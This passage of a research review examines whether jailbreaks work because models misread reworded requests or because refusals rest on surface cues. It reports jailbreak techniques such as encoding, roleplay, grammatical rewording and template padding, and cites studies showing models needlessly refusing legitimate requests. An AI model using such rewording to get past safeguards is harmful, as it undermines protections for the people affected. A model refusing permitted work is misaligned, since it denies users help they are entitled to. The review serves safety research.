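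Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier tested Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did not lose less accuracy.

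Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used encoded text, and for these the loss of accuracy does seem to reflect misreading. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding the question correlated with accuracy at 0.79, and Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some of the encodings that Opus 4.5 could. Attacks in ordinary language, such as roleplay, mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10% in the models more capable than Haiku.

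Zhu and colleagues also found that attacks reduced accuracy more when they added more text. Once they accounted for length, more surprising text had no clear additional effect, which is a small reason to doubt that unusual wording by itself impairs reading. Accuracy also fell more on questions that need more reasoning, so some of the loss may come from overloaded reasoning.

Neither study changed only the sentence structure. A more direct test would teach a model to refuse maths, then pose the same problems as commands, conditionals and sentences with nested clauses. If the model stopped refusing problems in some of these forms but solved them as accurately as before, misreading would be a very unlikely cause.

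### Correct answers from a familiar pattern

Models can answer factual questions without understanding them more easily than they can maths problems. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models learn to associate a subject area with a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with that template ask for a country, a model could learn to name a country whenever a question fits it.

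To control what the models learned, the researchers built a training set from pairs of names linked in Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. They sorted the pairs by relation (country, place of birth, genre and so on) and gave each relation its own template. They deliberately kept the wording neutral, for example describing Paris only as having "a fundamental association with" France. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples covering 17 relations.

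They then gave the models the first name of a pair and checked whether the models supplied the second. Each test sentence used either the relation's own template or another relation's, and came in five kinds of wording. The table shows the chat versions' accuracy, first with the relation's own template and then with another's. The examples are the paper's illustrations, since the training sentences were statements.

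| Wording | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
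| Paraphrase, new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

In the first three rows, accuracy starts at 0.90 or more and falls by 0.37 to 0.54 when the template belongs to another relation. The most striking result is in the antonym row, where reversing the sentence's meaning made almost no difference. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

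The neutral wording makes that conclusion less certain. Mozart has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and a sentence saying only that he is associated with something doesn't indicate which one to name. The template was often the best clue, so even a careful learner would have used it. The drop shows that models readily learn to rely on an informative template, but not that they prefer templates to meaning when the sentence provides both.

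The results in the random-word row also fit the paper's account poorly. Those sentences keep the parts of speech, yet the models answered them no better with the relation's own template than with another relation's template. The correct answers probably came from the name, since models tend to associate "Paris" with "France" in almost any sentence. The models evidently needed some of the familiar words as well as the part-of-speech pattern.

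Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned. On a tweet-sentiment test with synonym wordings, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on others, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Some gap was bound to appear, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym.

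In one test, adding text modelled on harmless training tasks cut OLMo-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 40% to 2.5% in the strongest case. But refusals rose in 9 of the 20 conditions, 8 of which used patterns from maths tasks. The pattern clearly affects refusals, but an unfamiliar one doesn't always reduce them.

These findings make it harder to separate misreading from shallow refusal. The shallow-refusal explanation usually assumes that a model reads the request properly to answer it, and that only the refusal relies on surface cues. If answers rely on surface cues too, a jailbreak might work without the model parsing the sentence or mistaking its aim. A familiar pattern would trigger a helpful reply, and the main words would supply its subject. It is uncertain how far this applies, because the answers in these experiments were mostly a single name or label. Correct multi-step instructions,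 or the solution to a maths problem, are much harder to produce from a pattern.

### Refusals set off by words

If refusal depends on surface cues, models should also refuse harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%.

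The partial refusals are the most informative. When someone asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then listed ways to pass the time. It had understood the idiom, at least by the time it wrote the list. In another reply it said it couldn't explain how to kill someone, "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had noticed that the question was about a game. Röttger and colleagues call this oversensitivity to particular words "lexical overfitting".

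Removing Llama 2's standard system prompt lowered full refusals from 38% to 14%. The model's understanding of the questions can hardly have changed that much, so most of those refusals probably weren't caused by misreading.

*Which Words a Model Fears* measured the effect of single words in eight open-weight models. Replacing one word with a harmless-sounding synonym lowered needless refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a neutral word changed them by no more than 2 points. Adding one irrelevant alarming word to requests the models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points.

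The researchers also asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat, which word didn't belong. When the word was at the end, the model named it with high confidence for 267 of 321 requests. But when it refused harmless requests in a related test, it nearly always treated the added word as part of what the person wanted. The model could tell that such words were out of place, but apparently didn't use this when deciding whether to refuse. These refusals involve both a small misreading and a surface cue, and behaviour alone doesn't show which came first.

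Some needless refusals don't depend on exact wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt said the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Paraphrasing the claim didn't remove the effect. Llama refused 11 or 12 times out of 200 with the lawyer version, depending on the wording, and in Apertus the paraphrase raised refusals from 34 to 57. The models seem to have responded to what the prompt claimed, although the paraphrases may have kept some of the same legal vocabulary.

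Newer models have largely stopped failing the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "close to saturated" for the six models it tested. Developers may have trained against these well-known examples, so the results don't show that wording no longer matters. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that models refused 20% of legitimate prompts in a more specialised field, biology research. Across all its prompts, including riskier ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for some models to 94.9% for another. Gaps that large on identical prompts must come mostly from what developers trained their models to refuse. GPT-5.5 even refused more of the legitimate prompts (58%) than of the borderline ones (52%).

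In Zhao and colleagues' study, the harmless requests that models refused still looked harmless in the activations, so a needless refusal does not necessarily mean that the model wrongly detected harm.

Complex sentences often keep a request's alarming words, so sensitivity to those words can't by itself explain why the sentences get past refusal. The explanation also needs evidence that grammatical form is a surface cue. For example, in experiments by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B's refusals of both harmful and harmless requests shifted with grammatical form.

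### Restating the request before answering

Having the model write down what a request means before it answers seems like a good test of misreading. If the model then refuses, it may have lacked only a correct parse.

Refusal often recovers when the intent of a request is stated first. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) had models state this intent before answering, and attack success fell substantially in several models and with three different wordings of the instruction. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) trained models on examples that summarise the user's intent, judge whether it is harmful and then refuse. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) gave the task to a separate guard model. With its 7-billion-parameter guard, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 74% to 0.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 55% to zero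 in Llama 3.1 8B. The guard was trained to detect harmful requests, so the drop can't be credited to restating the intent alone.

Reasoning makes less difference to ordinary requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), turning on reasoning mode changed the refusal rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning seems to help more when the harm is hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models often failed to refuse harmful aims they had to infer. However, more reasoning effort raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe replies from 27% to 65% and then to 80%.

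Misreading probably doesn't explain those failures, because the models could nearly always work out harmless aims of the same kind. Fu and colleagues classified the replies of the smaller GPT-oss-20b and found that it failed to recognise the harm in 73% of them at low reasoning effort and 13% at high effort. It gave a warning but still complied in 20% at low effort and 10% at high effort. By their classification, the same model sometimes missed the harm and sometimes recognised it without refusing, and extra reasoning mainly fixed the first problem.

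If a model refuses a reworded harmful request only after restating it, the refusal doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the original. Restating gives the model another chance to parse the request, but it also replaces an unusual sentence with a plain one. For example, "If a cake needed icing, what would the steps be?" becomes "The user wants instructions for icing a cake." A model that understood the conditional from the start might refuse a harmful request only after restating it, because the new sentence looks more like the ones it learned to refuse. *Intention Analysis* reports that models identified the intention correctly once they began stating it. This shows that they could recover the meaning when asked, but not whether they had already done so before the instruction.

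There is good evidence that the wording of a restatement matters even when the model parses the request correctly. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several lines of reasoning for each prompt in four open models, then several answers from each line. Refusal varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning. They also started a small DeepSeek model's reasoning about the same harmful request with different opening sentences. The model refused every time when the opening described someone asking it for the information, but almost always complied when the opening presented the question as something the model itself was trying to figure out.

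Both openings described the request accurately, so the difference can't come from better parsing. It may come from a representation of being asked to do something, which the imperative feature that Klerings and colleagues found could also be. The effect may be specific to small models trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules.

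Written reasoning can also help maintain a decision the model has already made. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) steered the same DeepSeek model away from refusing. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was kept and 70% when it was removed. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, 94% of refusals reversed, and the new text preserved about half of this effect after the steering stopped. Some of the recovery after a restatement could therefore come from the model having committed to a written description of the request, even if it understands the request no better than before.

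Reasoning can also make models less sensitive to alarming words. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on a request before answering. The trained models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, stayed about as safe, and relied less on words like "kill" when refusing. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models also answered more harmless but alarming requests when their safety examples explained what was wrong with each request. These results fit better with models learning to base refusals on more of what they read than with models only parsing requests better. Better parsing should do little for short questions that models already understand.

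But good reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning about safety could keep unsafe behaviour from before that training.

Reasoning could still restore refusal on deeply nested sentences by correcting misreadings, since it recovered much of the accuracy that CenterBench's models lost on them. Capable models have little to correct in a plain question or a past-tense request. To test whether better parsing explains the refusals, a model could restate each request both in its original grammatical form and in plain language. If both restatements restored refusal equally well, the benefit might come from rereading the sentence. If only the plain one did, the model had probably understood the request already but refused only when it appeared in a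 form it had learned to refuse.
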